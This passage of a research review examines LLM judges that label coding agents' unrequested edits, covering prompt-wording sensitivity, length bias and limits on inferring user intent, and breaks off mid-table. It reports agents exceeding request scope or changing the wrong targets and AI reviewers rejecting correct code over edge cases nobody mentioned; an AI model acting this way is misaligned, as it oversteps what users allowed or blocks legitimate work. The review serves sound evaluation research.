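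A model reviewing its own edits may keep an unrequested one because it favours its own work or because it reads the request the same way it did when editing. To tell these apart, researchers could find tasks where two agents made the same unrequested edit, such as adding a type guard to `parse_date`, and have one of them review both patches. If it removed the other agent's guard but kept its own, it would be favouring its own work. If it kept both, its reading of the request would be the more likely cause. The over-editing study already has patches from all 18 models for 114 of its tasks, so some suitable pairs may exist.

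## What changes when the judge's instructions are reworded

How a judge reads a request depends partly on the question researchers ask it. A careful judge could answer "Was this edit required?" and "Would the user object to it?" differently for the same edit. Verdicts should therefore change when new wording changes the question. If only the phrasing changes, any verdict that changes is wrong under one of the two wordings.

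### Four questions that sound alike

Suppose that, besides fixing `parse_date`, an agent adds a regression test, which checks that the bug doesn't come back, and renames a local variable.

| Flag an edit if… | Regression test | Renamed variable |
|---|---|---|
| the request does not require it | Flag, unless the project demands a test with every fix | Flag |
| it is beyond the scope of the request | Unclear, since the test concerns the same bug | Probably flag |
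| nobody could justify it | Don't flag | Unclear, since "the new name is clearer" is a reason |
| the user would object to it | Probably don't flag | Depends on the user |

Only the wording "the request does not require it" matches the definition of an unrequested edit. The choice of wording matters most for tests, which made up most of the agents' extra edits on SWE-bench Verified. A judge could correctly flag nearly all of these tests as not required and almost none as objectionable. The wording therefore affects how many edits are flagged, just as the definition of "unneeded" affected the precision of self-review.

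Some published prompts mix these questions. The self-review prompt that Goel and colleagues adapted tells the agent to remove whatever it cannot justify, but the justification must "state in one line why it is required to resolve the issue". An agent could admit that the regression test isn't required but still keep it because it had a good reason to add it.

In SWE-Misbehavior, the judge has to flag changes to the environment made "in ways NOT required or authorized by the task", which most naturally means changes that are neither required nor authorized. Do and colleagues told their human annotators to flag a change that was "unnecessary or unauthorized by the task", so either reason was enough. If a user allows an agent to install packages and it installs one it doesn't need, the annotators should flag the run and the judge should not. The judge's standard is therefore more lenient, so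 the difference in wording can't explain the 14 runs that Gemini-3-Flash flagged and the annotators didn't.

### Same policy, different words

No published experiment appears to have measured how rewording a judge's prompt changes its scope labels. Zhu and colleagues state that they ran no controlled test of how sensitive the judge in ANCHOR is to its prompt. Qu and colleagues removed a paragraph about scope from the agent's prompt rather than the judge's.

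The closest controlled test, *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026), gave judges records of agents' runs and a written policy, and asked whether each run was safe. It kept the runs the same and rewrote the policy in three ways: restructuring its sentences, replacing phrases with synonyms ("must not" became "is prohibited from"), or moving its exceptions into a separate section at the front. Three annotators had to agree that each rewrite preserved the original's meaning, including its scope, exceptions and burden of proof.

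The judges also labelled each run three times under the original policy, because some verdicts change even when the prompt stays the same. The three middle columns below show how many more verdicts changed after a rewrite than after a rerun with the original policy. The last column shows the share of verdicts that changed when the researchers replaced a strict policy with a lenient one.

| Judge | Plain rerun | Sentences restructured | Synonyms | Exceptions moved | Strict to lenient |
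|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | +1.3 | −0.6 | +2.7 | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | +3.5 | +1.1 | +6.4 | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | +1.2 | +0.6 | +9.1 | 70.5% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 1.1% | +10.4 | +5.8 | +6.6 | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.8 | 59.0% |

The policy's content clearly affects the verdicts. When the policy became more lenient, 515 of the 516 verdicts that changed went from unsafe to safe. Weng and colleagues conclude that judges react to meaningful and meaningless changes "with comparable strength". This overstates their results, because the change from strict to lenient altered at least three times as many verdicts as any rewrite that kept the meaning.

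Still, the meaningless changes were large enough to matter for the smaller models. Ambiguous cases don't explain the effect, although the study deliberately oversampled them from one of the two main datasets. They made up half of the runs taken from that dataset, compared with about 10% of the dataset as a whole. Among its clear cases, the share of verdicts that changed was 2.7 to 6.5 percentage points higher with rewrites than with reruns. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the only frontier model in the study, rewording had no effect beyond the variation between reruns.

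Gemini-3-Flash was the most sensitive to wording overall, and SWE-Misbehavior used it as the judge for its main results. Those results may not change by the same amount, since the question and the runs were different. Sensitivity also depends on the policy. Of the four smaller judges, GPT-5.4-mini was the least sensitive under the main policy and the most sensitive under a second one, so researchers can't assume that a judge that was stable in one study will be stable in another.

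Runs ranked in a similar order from safest to least safe under the original and rewritten policies, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.94. But 2.9% to 7.4% of runs switched between pass and fail. A scope judge that blocks edits or rejects patches would have the same problem, because it gives each edit a single verdict.

### Strict wording helps some judges and hurts others

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested judges on the run records of coding agents. For each record, a judge decided whether the agent had met one written criterion, such as a rule about using tools, and the researchers compared its answer with a human label. They tried a default prompt, a flexible one that allowed equivalent wording, and a strict one that required the criterion to be met explicitly and completely.

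The table below reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of a judge's accuracy on criteria the agent met and its accuracy on criteria the agent didn't meet. The first column gives the score on the full set of coding items, and the other columns give the change in points on a fifth of the benchmark.

| Judge | Default prompt | Flexible | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.3 | −2.5 | −9.2 |
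| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 81.3 | −8.1 | −1.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 80.8 | −4.1 | −4.6 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 78.7 | +1.8 | +2.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 77.1 | −5.6 | +8.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.0 | −5.2 | +11.8 |

The sample is a fifth of the coding items, or about 170, so changes of a few points could be chance, but the largest changes are enough to reverse the ranking of the judges. If the default scores on this sample were similar to those on the full set, Kimi K2.6 would lead Qwen3.5-27B by about 10 points with the default prompt and trail it by about 11 with the strict one.

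Peng and colleagues conclude that weaker models are more sensitive to the prompt. But Kimi K2.6, the strongest of the six on coding, lost more from strict wording than GPT-OSS-120B gained. Another possible explanation is that strict wording corrects a lenient judge but makes a strict one too harsh. In the same study, GPT-5.4 tended to turn optional conditions into requirements, while Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps. Neither model was in the prompt test, so this explanation is untested. If it is right, a prompt change that improves one judge could make another worse.

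A judge can also react too little to a change in its instructions. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of criteria for answers to health questions, which should have reversed the verdicts. The verdicts reversed in only 16.8% of cases in one set and 32.2% in another. A judge that ignores its instructions will look stable under rewording, so a stability test should include at least one change that ought to alter the verdicts.

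### Adding a third label

Some scope judges can answer *unsure*, while others have only two labels. None of the experiments above compared two labels with three, or tested whether requiring a written reason changes the verdict.

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) provides some indirect evidence on labels. It gave 25 judges 880 text items, each with two versions of the same instruction. Compared with a plain rerun, rewording lowered agreement by a further 5.7 percentage points when judges decided whether a statement was true, and by a further 18.1 points when they rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. Coherence was still the least stable task after the researchers merged its five ratings into two, so the number of labels can't fully explain the difference. "Coherent" may be vaguer than "true", and "over-editing" seems closer to "coherent" in this respect.

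The number of labels also affects kappa, even if no verdict changes. In the over-editing study, two models sorted 10,000 steps from agents' runs into six types, such as reproducing the bug or writing the fix. They agreed on 84.4% of steps, with a kappa of 0.69. When Goel and colleagues merged the types into two, debugging and everything else, agreement rose to 89.1%, but kappa fell to 0.55. A fair comparison of two and three scope labels must therefore convert both sets of verdicts to the same labels before calculating kappa.

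Researchers would also need to decide in advance how to count *unsure* labels. If a judge labels 40 of 200 edits *unrequested* and 20 *unsure*, the rate of unrequested edits is 20% if the *unsure* edits count as requested, 30% if they count as unrequested, and 22% if researchers leave them out.

### An experiment for scope labels

To measure the effect of wording on scope labels, researchers could have one judge label the same 200 edits under two prompts that ask the same question. Each edit should come from a different patch, because verdicts on blocks from the same patch may change together. The results might look like this:

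| | Unrequested under B | Requested under B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested under A | 34 | 6 | 40 |
| Requested under A | 18 | 142 | 160 |
| Total | 52 | 148 | 200 |

Switching from wording A to wording B moves 18 edits to "unrequested" and 6 to "requested". That changes 24 verdicts, or 12%, and the reported rate of unrequested edits rises from 20% to 26%. Kappa between the two sets of verdicts is 0.66.

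An exact McNemar test shows whether the 6-point rise could be chance. It ignores the 176 edits whose verdict stayed the same and asks how often 24 fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 18 to 6:

p = 2 × P(6 or fewer heads in 24 tosses) ≈ 0.02

The rise is therefore unlikely to be due to chance. The 80 blocks that Goel and colleagues prepared would be too few to show this, because with the same proportions, about 7 verdicts would change in one direction and 2 in the other, giving a p-value of 0.18.

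The McNemar test can also miss a serious problem, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. If 12 edits had moved in each direction, the rate would be 20% under both wordings and p would be 1. But 12% of verdicts would still have changed, and 12 of the 40 edits flagged under wording A would no longer be flagged under B. Studies should therefore report the share of changed verdicts alongside the change in the rate.

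The share of changed verdicts also gives a minimum error rate, as disagreement between two judges does. If both wordings mean the same thing, the judge's error rate, averaged over the two, is at least 6%.

The judge should also label the edits twice under each wording, to show how often its verdicts change without rewording. If 5% change, rewording accounts for roughly 7 of the 12 percentage points. Bellibatlu and colleagues warn that this subtraction is misleading for a very inconsistent judge, because its agreement is already so low that rewording can't reduce it much further. They don't interpret results for judges that give the same verdict on a rerun less than 90% of the time.

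When a judge's instructions are reworded, someone other than the person who wrote them should check that both versions have the same meaning. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of their benchmark partly because one instruction had reversed the meaning of the answers, which made judges look less stable than they were.

The same edits could be used to test other changes to the instructions, such as reversing the order of the labels or requiring the judge to give a reason. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) uses a suitable design for chat answers, in which five judges label every item under six conditions, including swapping the order of the answers and telling the judge to check the evidence before choosing.

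### Boundary cases, votes and checklists

One remedy is to add rules for difficult cases to the prompt, such as counting a regression test as requested only if the project requires tests with fixes. This would settle many of the disagreements in the table of four questions, because the judge would no longer have to choose a standard itself. Peng and colleagues similarly revised their human annotators' guidelines after a pilot to prevent repeated mistakes. Two groups then labelled the full benchmark independently and agreed on 90.4% of items (kappa 0.81), though the study doesn't show how much of that agreement came from the revision.

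It is less certain whether boundary cases make a judge more stable. Many of them are exceptions, and in the safety study, moving the exceptions had the largest effect on two of the three judges that were clearly sensitive to wording. One judge called a run unsafe every time under the original policy, but safe after an exception unrelated to the run was moved. Anyone who adds boundary cases should keep their text and position fixed, and test the prompt again after any change.

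Another option is to repeat the same prompt and take the majority verdict. Peng and colleagues found that this made judges more accurate, with most of the gain coming from the first three to five votes. But voting only removes random variation. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a study by Yagubyan that repeated each evaluation fifty times and found that equivalent prompts still produced different majority verdicts in a quarter of cases.

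Taking the majority verdict across several wordings might work better, but Weng and colleagues leave testing this to future work. The benefit would depend on whether the changes are spread evenly across edits or concentrated in some of them. Suppose again that 12% of verdicts differ between two wordings. If every edit has the same small chance of an unusual verdict, about 6.4% per wording, two majority verdicts, each from three separate wordings, would differ on only about 2% of edits. If instead the verdict is equally likely to go either way on 24% of edits and never changes on the rest, the majorities would still differ on 12%. Voting also makes sense only if the wordings are versions of the same question. "Not required", "cannot be justified" and "the user would object" are different criteria, so a majority across them wouldn't show whether an edit meets any particular one.

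The evidence for checklists written before the agent runs is better, though it concerns accuracy more than stability. In ANCHOR, where every item had a fixed pass condition, the judge agreed well with the engineers. On the coding items used by Peng and colleagues, GPT-5.4 scored 89.4, close to the human annotators' 90.5. Writing the checklist in advance also stops researchers from choosing the wording that gives the rate they prefer.

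A checklist doesn't remove the effect of the surrounding instructions. The changes of up to 11.8 points between prompts occurred with the same criteria, after Peng and colleagues had removed those too ambiguous to label. An item such as "the patch contains no unrelated changes" also leaves the judge to decide what counts as unrelated. A more specific item, such as "the patch renames no existing variables", is easier to judge but misses the same problems a fixed rule would.

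The judge should also answer one item at a time. When Peng and colleagues put four or five criteria about a coding run into a single call, every judge they tested became less accurate, often by more than 10 points. Goel and colleagues had each model review all the blocks of its own patch together, so the models might have found more of the unneeded code with a separate call for each block.

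## Whether judges favour thorough or brief work

A judge that favours thorough work may accept edits that nobody asked for, such as a regression test or a type guard. If it favours brief work, it may instead flag edits that the request required, such as the block that handles spaces when that was requested in the `parse_date` report.

Suppose people label 50 of 100 edits as unrequested. One judge fails to flag 15 of those 50 and makes no other mistakes. Another flags all 50 but also flags 15 requested edits. Agreement and kappa may not distinguish these two judges.

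| | Favours thorough work | Favours brief work |
|---|---|---|
| Unrequested edits passed | 15 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Requested edits flagged | 0 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| Agreement with people | 85% | 85% |
| Kappa | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Reported rate of unrequested edits | 35% | 65% |

Real judges can differ in the same way. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models a correct and a buggy program for each of over 700 tasks and asked whether each program met its requirement. On QuixBugs, a set of algorithm problems, Mistral-Small-3.1 accepted 40% of the buggy programs and rejected 40% of the correct ones. Llama-3.1-8B accepted 27.5% and rejected 52.5%. Both were right 60% of the time, but Llama was stricter.

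### Length bias in judges of chat answers

Early research on length bias concerned chat answers. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues listed a preference for longer answers among four weaknesses of language-model judges, as *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* recounts. In 2024, Ye and colleagues tested for this preference along with eleven other biases.

Training may be one source of a preference for longer work. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on the quality of AI-written code, cites a study by Singhal and colleagues of reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, a reward model trained on people's preferences scores a language model's answers. Singhal and colleagues found improvements in reward "to largely be driven by increasing response length", and traced this to the reward models. If an agent and a judge both learned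 from such rewards, the judge might favour the same extra work that the agent tends to produce. According to the review, though, this research didn't examine code quality directly.

More recent chat judges don't all favour length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested them on pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other. On a scale where positive scores mean a preference for the longer answer, Gemini and Llama judges scored between +0.24 and +0.44, GPT-4o scored −0.04 and a Claude judge scored −0.12. In other pairs, the shorter answer was missing some content, and every judge chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. The Claude judge therefore penalized filler but not completeness, which is roughly what a scope judge needs to do.

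### Changing the code but not its behaviour

In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges of code respond to features that don't affect what a program does. They asked judges to say whether solutions to 200 problems in each of five programming languages were correct, using one correct and one wrong solution per problem. Then they altered the solutions without changing their behaviour, for example by adding functions that the program never calls. The table shows the share of Python solutions that two judges accepted as correct.

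| Change to the code | Gemini-2.0-Flash: correct solutions | Gemini-2.0-Flash: wrong solutions | GPT-4o: correct solutions | GPT-4o: wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.7% | 36.5% | 84.7% | 36.9% |
| One uncalled function | 81.6% | 43.2% | 77.7% | 32.8% |
| Eight uncalled functions | 89.3% | 53.4% | Not tested | Not tested |
| The comment "correct code" | 88.1% | 48.2% | 92.2% | 49.0% |
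| Variables renamed to 24 random letters | 84.3% | 48.2% | 87.3% | 44.6% |

Adding one uncalled function to a program made Gemini more lenient and GPT-4o stricter. Adding eight made the programs five to six times as long, and Gemini then accepted 10 percentage points more of the correct solutions and 17 points more of the wrong ones, so it became slightly worse at telling them apart. Moon and colleagues suggest that a single uncalled function may raise doubts about the code that offset the effect of length.

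Another experiment points towards a preference for brevity. In *Bias in the Loop: Auditing LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) had judges choose between a correct and a wrong answer to the same problem. They left the answers unchanged but told the judge that the first was "extended, highly detailed" and the second "concise, to-the-point". On 2,103 code-writing pairs, each shown in both orders, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B chose the first answer 58% of the time without this note and 29% with it. The accuracy of a larger GPT-based judge, tested only with the correct answer first, fell from 80.0% to 70.0%.

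When the note instead described the first answer as giving "detailed step-by-step reasoning", the GPT-based judge's accuracy rose to 86.9%, so the effect isn't simply a bias against detail. Accuracy rose to 89.2% when the note called the answer a "refined revision". The code was the same each time, so the description affected the judge's accuracy. A scope judge that reads the agent's own report might likewise rate "handled related edge cases" more favourably than "added extra checks".

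*Conv-to-Bench* (2026) offers some evidence against a length bias. Its judges checked code against a list of requirements, and their scores had a low, statistically insignificant correlation with answer length. The paper concludes that the judges had no verbosity bias. This evidence is weaker than what a controlled change to the code would provide, because longer answers may also differ in quality, which could hide a preference for length.

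Asking a judge for reasons can also make it stricter. With a plain yes-or-no question, GPT-4o rejected 35.9% of the correct programs in MBPP, one of the benchmarks that Jin and Chen used. It rejected 74.1% when it also had to explain its answer, and 87.9% when it had to fix any program it rejected. The share of buggy programs it accepted fell from 3.7% to almost zero. The effect was much smaller for Gemini-2.0-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

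Across all five models, 14.1% of the wrong rejections that came with reasons cited a requirement that the task didn't contain. The same misreading would lead a scope judge to accept edits that nobody requested. If a judge misreads the task as requiring `parse_date` to handle numbers, it will reject a correct fix that lacks a type guard, but it will accept the guard as requested when an agent adds one.

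### What carries over to scope labels

In all of these code experiments, judges assessed correctness or chose the better answer. Uncalled functions shouldn't affect whether a program is correct, but a scope judge should flag them, so the padding results don't predict how a scope judge would label the padding itself. They are more relevant to how it would label the rest of the patch. A judge might plausibly accept a type guard more readily when tests and reassuring comments surround it, though this is untested.

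The experiments show that features with no effect on behaviour can shift a code judge's verdicts in either direction, depending on the judge and the kind of change. Many of the models were small or dated from 2024 and 2025, and current frontier models may be less sensitive to these features. The ANCHOR judge's leniency on partial evidence doesn't settle whether judges favour thorough or brief work, because it excused missing work rather than extra work.

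### Tests largely decide the rate

Goel and colleagues count as extra every edit to a test file, plus every other block that the task's tests don't need. On SWE-bench Verified, 61% of these extra edits are tests, 21% are code, 13% are documentation and 5% are comments or formatting. Together they come to roughly 19,000 of the 30,265 blocks in the agents' patches. A judge's treatment of each kind could therefore change the reported rate a great deal:

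| Extra edits that the judge flags | Approximate blocks | Share of all blocks |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 19,000 | 63% |
| All except tests | 7,400 | 24% |
| All except tests and documentation | 4,900 | 16% |
| Code only | 4,000 | 13% |

These estimates assume that the judge flags nothing else, and they use extra edits as a stand-in for unrequested ones. Even so, whether a judge accepts unrequested tests could matter more than all its other decisions combined. On DeepSWE, where the tasks are new features, tests make up only 26% of the extra edits and code makes up 58%.

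How a judge treats tests also affects comparisons between agents. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-6.1 Sol edited test files in all 377 of its patches, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 45 of 367. When Goel and colleagues counted every block and treated tests as unneeded, the average needed share was 27% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 85% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. When they counted only code, the shares were 89% and 93%. A judge that flags tests would therefore rate GPT-6.1 Sol far below Claude Sonnet 5.5, while one that accepts them would rate the two similarly.

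The tests that the agents added were useful. They caught 68.1% of the 1,962 small bugs that the researchers planted, compared with 45.6% for the existing tests in the same files and 77.1% for the benchmark's own tests. They also caught 102 bugs that the benchmark's tests missed.

However, some added tests protect code that the task didn't need. In patches with both test edits and unneeded code, 37.8% of the test blocks referred to names that appeared only in the unneeded code. When Goel and colleagues simulated pruning with the agents' tests, the tests prevented the removal of 617 of 2,717 unneeded blocks. A judge that favours thorough work might similarly accept an unneeded type guard because it comes with a test.

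### Why length is a poor shortcut

The over-editing study suggests that an edit's length is a poor sign of surplus code, so a judge that prefers brevity may penalise requested work. On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer did, but the ratio was 1.09 without test files and 0.86 for code alone. Whether the agents seem to write more or less than developers therefore depends on which files are counted.

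Goel and colleagues also tested whether a code block's size predicts that it lies outside every function the developer changed. Of 14,591 blocks, 2,607 did. They scored each predictor by the chance that it ranks a random block outside those functions above a random block inside them, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Size scored 0.478, while the flag from undoing a block and rerunning the tests scored 0.718. So a judge that flagged the longest blocks would do no better than chance at finding blocks outside the functions the developer changed.

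For whole patches, size was slightly more informative. The share of a patch's blocks outside the developer's functions had a correlation of 0.25 with the patch's length relative to the developer's, and 0.40 with the share of its lines that were unneeded. But models that write similar amounts of code can still differ in how much of it is unneeded. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6.1 Sol wrote 0.86 and 0.84 lines of code for each line the developer wrote, but on average 7.8% of Claude Sonnet 5's code blocks were unneeded, compared with 11.3% of GPT-6.1 Sol's.

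### The judge in SlopCodeBench

One benchmark used a judge specifically to look for surplus code. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *SlopCodeBench*, had agents repeatedly extend their own programs as the specification grew. In the first release, a judge checked the code against 45 criteria for verbosity, including "narration comments", "handrolled standard operations" and "unrequested features". The benchmark's verbosity score was

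verbosity = (rule violations + judge's flags) / lines of code + (trivial wrappers + single-use functions) / all functions

A program finds the rule violations by searching the code for fixed patterns. A trivial wrapper is a function that only returns another function's result.

The criteria favour brevity because they all describe kinds of excess. The judge can mark an agent down for writing too much but can't credit it for code that the specification required. The formula also counts every function called only once, even if the specification requires it. This may be reasonable for measuring verbosity, but it is a poor basis for judging scope.

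Dividing by lines of code can have the opposite effect. Suppose a 200-line program has 10 violations and flags, so the first part of its score is 10/200, or 0.050. The agent then adds a 100-line feature that nobody requested, and the judge flags the whole feature once. That part of the score falls to 11/300, or 0.037, so the unrequested feature makes the program look less verbose.

The release doesn't compare the judge's flags with human labels. It also combines all 45 criteria into one score, with no separate rate for unrequested features. Orlanski and colleagues describe the release as an exploratory version, and their 2026 paper no longer uses a judge for the score. It instead measures verbosity as the share of lines that match one of 137 fixed patterns or duplicate other code. This measure is easier to reproduce, but it doesn't flag an unrequested feature that is written concisely.

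The later paper also shows that asking agents for brevity can worsen their results. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) gave some agents a prompt listing wordy and over-engineered patterns to avoid. GPT-5.5's verbosity fell from 0.32 to 0.21, but it passed every test at 18 of 196 stages, down from 29. GPT-5.3 Codex also became less verbose but passed as many stages as before. Developers who train or select agents with a judge that prefers brevity should check whether the agents start leaving out required work.

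### How to measure and limit the bias

The simplest remedy is to report separate rates for code, tests and documentation. A program can sort most edits by file name and folder, as Goel and colleagues do, so the sorting doesn't depend on the judge. They recommend separating tests from code when comparing patch sizes, and the same advice applies to scope labels. But their 80-block packet contains only code, so it can't be used to measure how judges treat tests and documentation, even after engineers label it.

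Separate rates don't help with a type guard, because it is code, like the fix itself. For such edits, researchers can pad control patches with changes that are certainly unrequested, such as the uncalled functions that Moon and colleagues added. A good scope judge should flag the padding and leave its labels for the other blocks unchanged. The controls should include different amounts of padding, because a judge may react differently to one added function than to eight. An uncalled function is easier to spot than a plausible guard, so a judge that passes this test may still miss the guard.

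To test whether a judge flags long but required work, which padding alone can't show, researchers could keep the patch the same and change the request. One version of the `parse_date` report would ask only for `None` on an empty string, and another would also ask for a type guard and a regression test, so the correct labels for the guard and the test would change. A judge that favours thorough work would tend to accept both edits under either request, while one that favours brief work would tend to flag them under either.

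Other remedies look less promising. Showing the judge one solution at a time, as the study of code generation and summarization did partly to limit verbosity bias, didn't stop padding from affecting the judges that Moon and colleagues tested. Asking the judge to write test cases first didn't remove the biases either, and it lowered Gemini-2.0-Flash's average accuracy on unaltered code from 71.6% to 66.8%.

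Studies should also report how often the judge misses unrequested edits and how often it raises false alarms, separately for each kind of edit, because a combined rate depends on how common each kind is. For example, suppose a judge passes 80% of unrequested tests and 20% of unrequested code. If the extra tests and code in the over-editing study all count as unrequested, the judge would miss 65% of them on SWE-bench Verified but 39% on DeepSWE, because tests make up a larger share on SWE-bench Verified.

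## Whether a judge can know what the user meant

Even a judge with no preference for thorough or brief work can get a label wrong, because the request may not show what the user wanted. Suppose a user asks an agent to fix `parse_date` and doesn't mention tests. Some people who send that message would want a regression test, and others wouldn't. The agent and a judge that reads the same message both have to guess which kind of user this is.

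### The information argument

If the user's intended scope can affect the judge's verdict only through the request and the repository, then

I(intent; verdict) ≤ I(intent; request and repository)

where I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. This is the data-processing inequality. In words, no amount of clever processing can extract more about what a user meant than the request and the repository contain.

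Suppose 60% of the users who send identical words about identical code want a regression test. The judge sees the same input every time. If it always answers "wanted", it is right 60% of the time. If it always answers "not wanted", it is right 40% of the time, and any mixture of the two answers falls in between. So no judge can be right about that test more than 60% of the time, and neither can the agent when it decides whether to write the test.

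General knowledge about programmers doesn't raise the maximum accuracy a judge can reach from the request and the repository. A judge might use it to estimate that 60% of users want the test, but not to identify which ones. A judge that had memorized the developer's fix for a public benchmark would be an exception, because it would have another source of information.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) applies the inequality to language-model judges and tests how they perform without material they need. Three judges assessed 1,100 claims that people had checked against source documents. Their balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587 when they saw only the claim, where 0.5 is chance, and between 0.775 and 0.795 when they also saw the document. Without the document, the most expensive judge did much worse than the cheapest did with it, despite costing 10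 to 17 times as much. The test used factual claims rather than code edits, and most of the paper's quantitative predictions failed, but this result is what one would expect from the argument.

Feedback from a judge that hasn't seen the instructions can make an answer worse. In another experiment, two small models revised their answers using such feedback, and the share of the instructions' constraints that they met fell from 84% to 70%. The share fell nearly as much when the judge saw the user's request but not the constraints. When the researchers told the models to revise without any feedback, it rose to 87%. An agent that drops edits on a scope judge's advice could likewise discard work the user requested.

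The argument doesn't affect every scope label. Scope depends on what the request requires, not on what most users would like, and a judge can often determine what is required from the request and the repository. The limit matters most when the request has several reasonable readings, as with "delete the old branch" in a repository with three old branches.

### What an agent leaves unused

The inequality sets only an upper limit, and an agent may be well below it. After fifty steps, the agent may have lost track of a sentence in the request. A judge that reads the same sentence alongside the finished edit could then be right where the agent was wrong, even with no more information. Self-review offers some support for this, since models that reread the issue and their own patch dropped about a third of their unneeded blocks.

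Checking an edit may also be easier than planning one. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), models wrote solutions to difficult mathematics problems and then checked their own steps. Every model judged steps correctly more often than it wrote them correctly.

That advantage depends on the task. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that when a question has many correct answers, producing one can be easier than checking an arbitrary answer. Most bug reports have many acceptable fixes. An agent can stay within scope by finding one small fix, but a judge has to rule on any extra edit an agent might make, such as a type guard, a changelog entry or a renamed variable. Nobody appears to have measured whether staying within scope is easier than judging it.

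A second model can also make an agent's edits worse. *Adversarial Review* (2026) describes a request to add a `header_rows` argument to a table writer in the astronomy library Astropy. An agent working alone did this with a 24-line patch. In another setup, a reviewer and a critic discussed the plan with the agent. The reviewer asked what would happen if the user called `read()` separately, and the critic didn't reject the question as out of scope. The agent then added a `read()` method and removed an existing class variable, and its 32-line patch failed the hidden tests. This is only one case, but Jin and Chen found similar behaviour often enough to create a category called "Overthink Edge", in which reviewers reject correct code over edge cases that weren't mentioned in the task.

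### Requests that leave the target open

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how agents behave as a request becomes vaguer. Its benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 operations tasks, such as deleting stale branches or rolling back a release. Each task has 32 versions of the request, which differ in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they identify the target and how far-reaching a mistake would be. The environment and the permitted action stay the same.

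The researchers set the boundary by writing two lists for each task by hand: the objects the agent should change and the objects it must leave alone. After a run, a program compares the environment with its earlier state and checks the differences and the logged actions against these lists. This check uses no language model. A run is a safe success if the agent performed the intended action, changed no wrong object and did nothing broader than necessary.

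Agents acted in roughly half to four-fifths of runs, depending on the model and the agent framework. The table covers only those runs, and one run can count in both of the last two rows.

| Outcome when the agent acted | Target named exactly | Target most ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Safe success | 67.9% | 8.6% |
| Wrong target | 9.6% | 75.1% |
| Exceeded the scope | 31.4% | 87.0% |

Agents exceeded the scope in almost a third of these runs even though the request named the target exactly. Some of those requests were vague in other ways, but a judge with the same information as the agent could probably have caught many of the mistakes.

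Requests with the most ambiguous targets might refer to "the old one" when several objects fit. A judge could reasonably conclude that the agent should have asked, but could not tell which object the user meant. The program's verdicts are repeatable, but it can identify the right object only because it has information the agent lacks: the researchers recorded the object before removing it from the request. Ji and colleagues also acknowledge that allowing only one safe action per task may penalize defensible alternatives.

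*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also holds agents to the same constraints whether or not anyone has told the agents about them. When the constraints were vague or missing, the share of runs that complied fell by 73.0 percentage points, while the share that completed the task fell by only 2.1. This is good evidence that users should state their limits but poor evidence that agents ignore limits, because the agents in many of these runs had no clear statement of the rule they broke. The permission checkers that Yang and colleagues tested were likewise scored against hidden rules in the answer key.

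### Predicting the next edit request

*Edit Recommendation* (Kikuta, 2026) tested more directly whether models can work out what a user wants. The test set has 1,136 real conversations in which a chat assistant produced something, most often code, and the user then asked for a change. Each model read the conversation up to that request and predicted five edits the user might ask for.

The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, included the user's actual request among its five predictions 47% of the time. The rate was 57% for requests that added no information beyond the conversation and 18% for those that did. Judging from these three rates, about a quarter of the requests added new information. For example, one user had asked for help with an email about a training session, then wanted it to mention that the session could take place during the team's regular Monday meeting, which hadn't come up earlier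 in the conversation.

A separate model, Claude Haiku 5.5, judged whether each prediction matched the real request. It agreed with one human annotator on 93 of 100 cases (kappa 0.86). The judge voted three times on each case. It agreed with the annotator on 91 of the 96 cases where its votes were unanimous and on 2 of the 4 where they split.

The judge was given the user's actual request and only had to compare two pieces of text, so the 93% doesn't mean that the judge could tell what users wanted. A model can recognize a wish fairly reliably once the user has stated it, but predicting the wish beforehand is much harder.

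The 47% doesn't estimate a scope judge's accuracy either, because predicting a request from scratch is harder than deciding whether a user wanted one particular edit, and some users only decide what they want after seeing the result. The drop from 57% to 18% is more relevant because it shows how much worse even a strong model does when the conversation lacks the information it needs.

### What people approve

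Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, ran a simulation in which 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant that helped with email, travel and other everyday tasks. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The assigned tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven went beyond what the user had asked for.

One group decided on every action. A second group decided only on actions a model escalated to them. A third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, then decided on actions covered by "ask". The table shows how often participants approved each overreaching action when asked.

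| Overreaching action | Decided on everything | Model escalated | Own "ask" rule |
|---|---|---|---|
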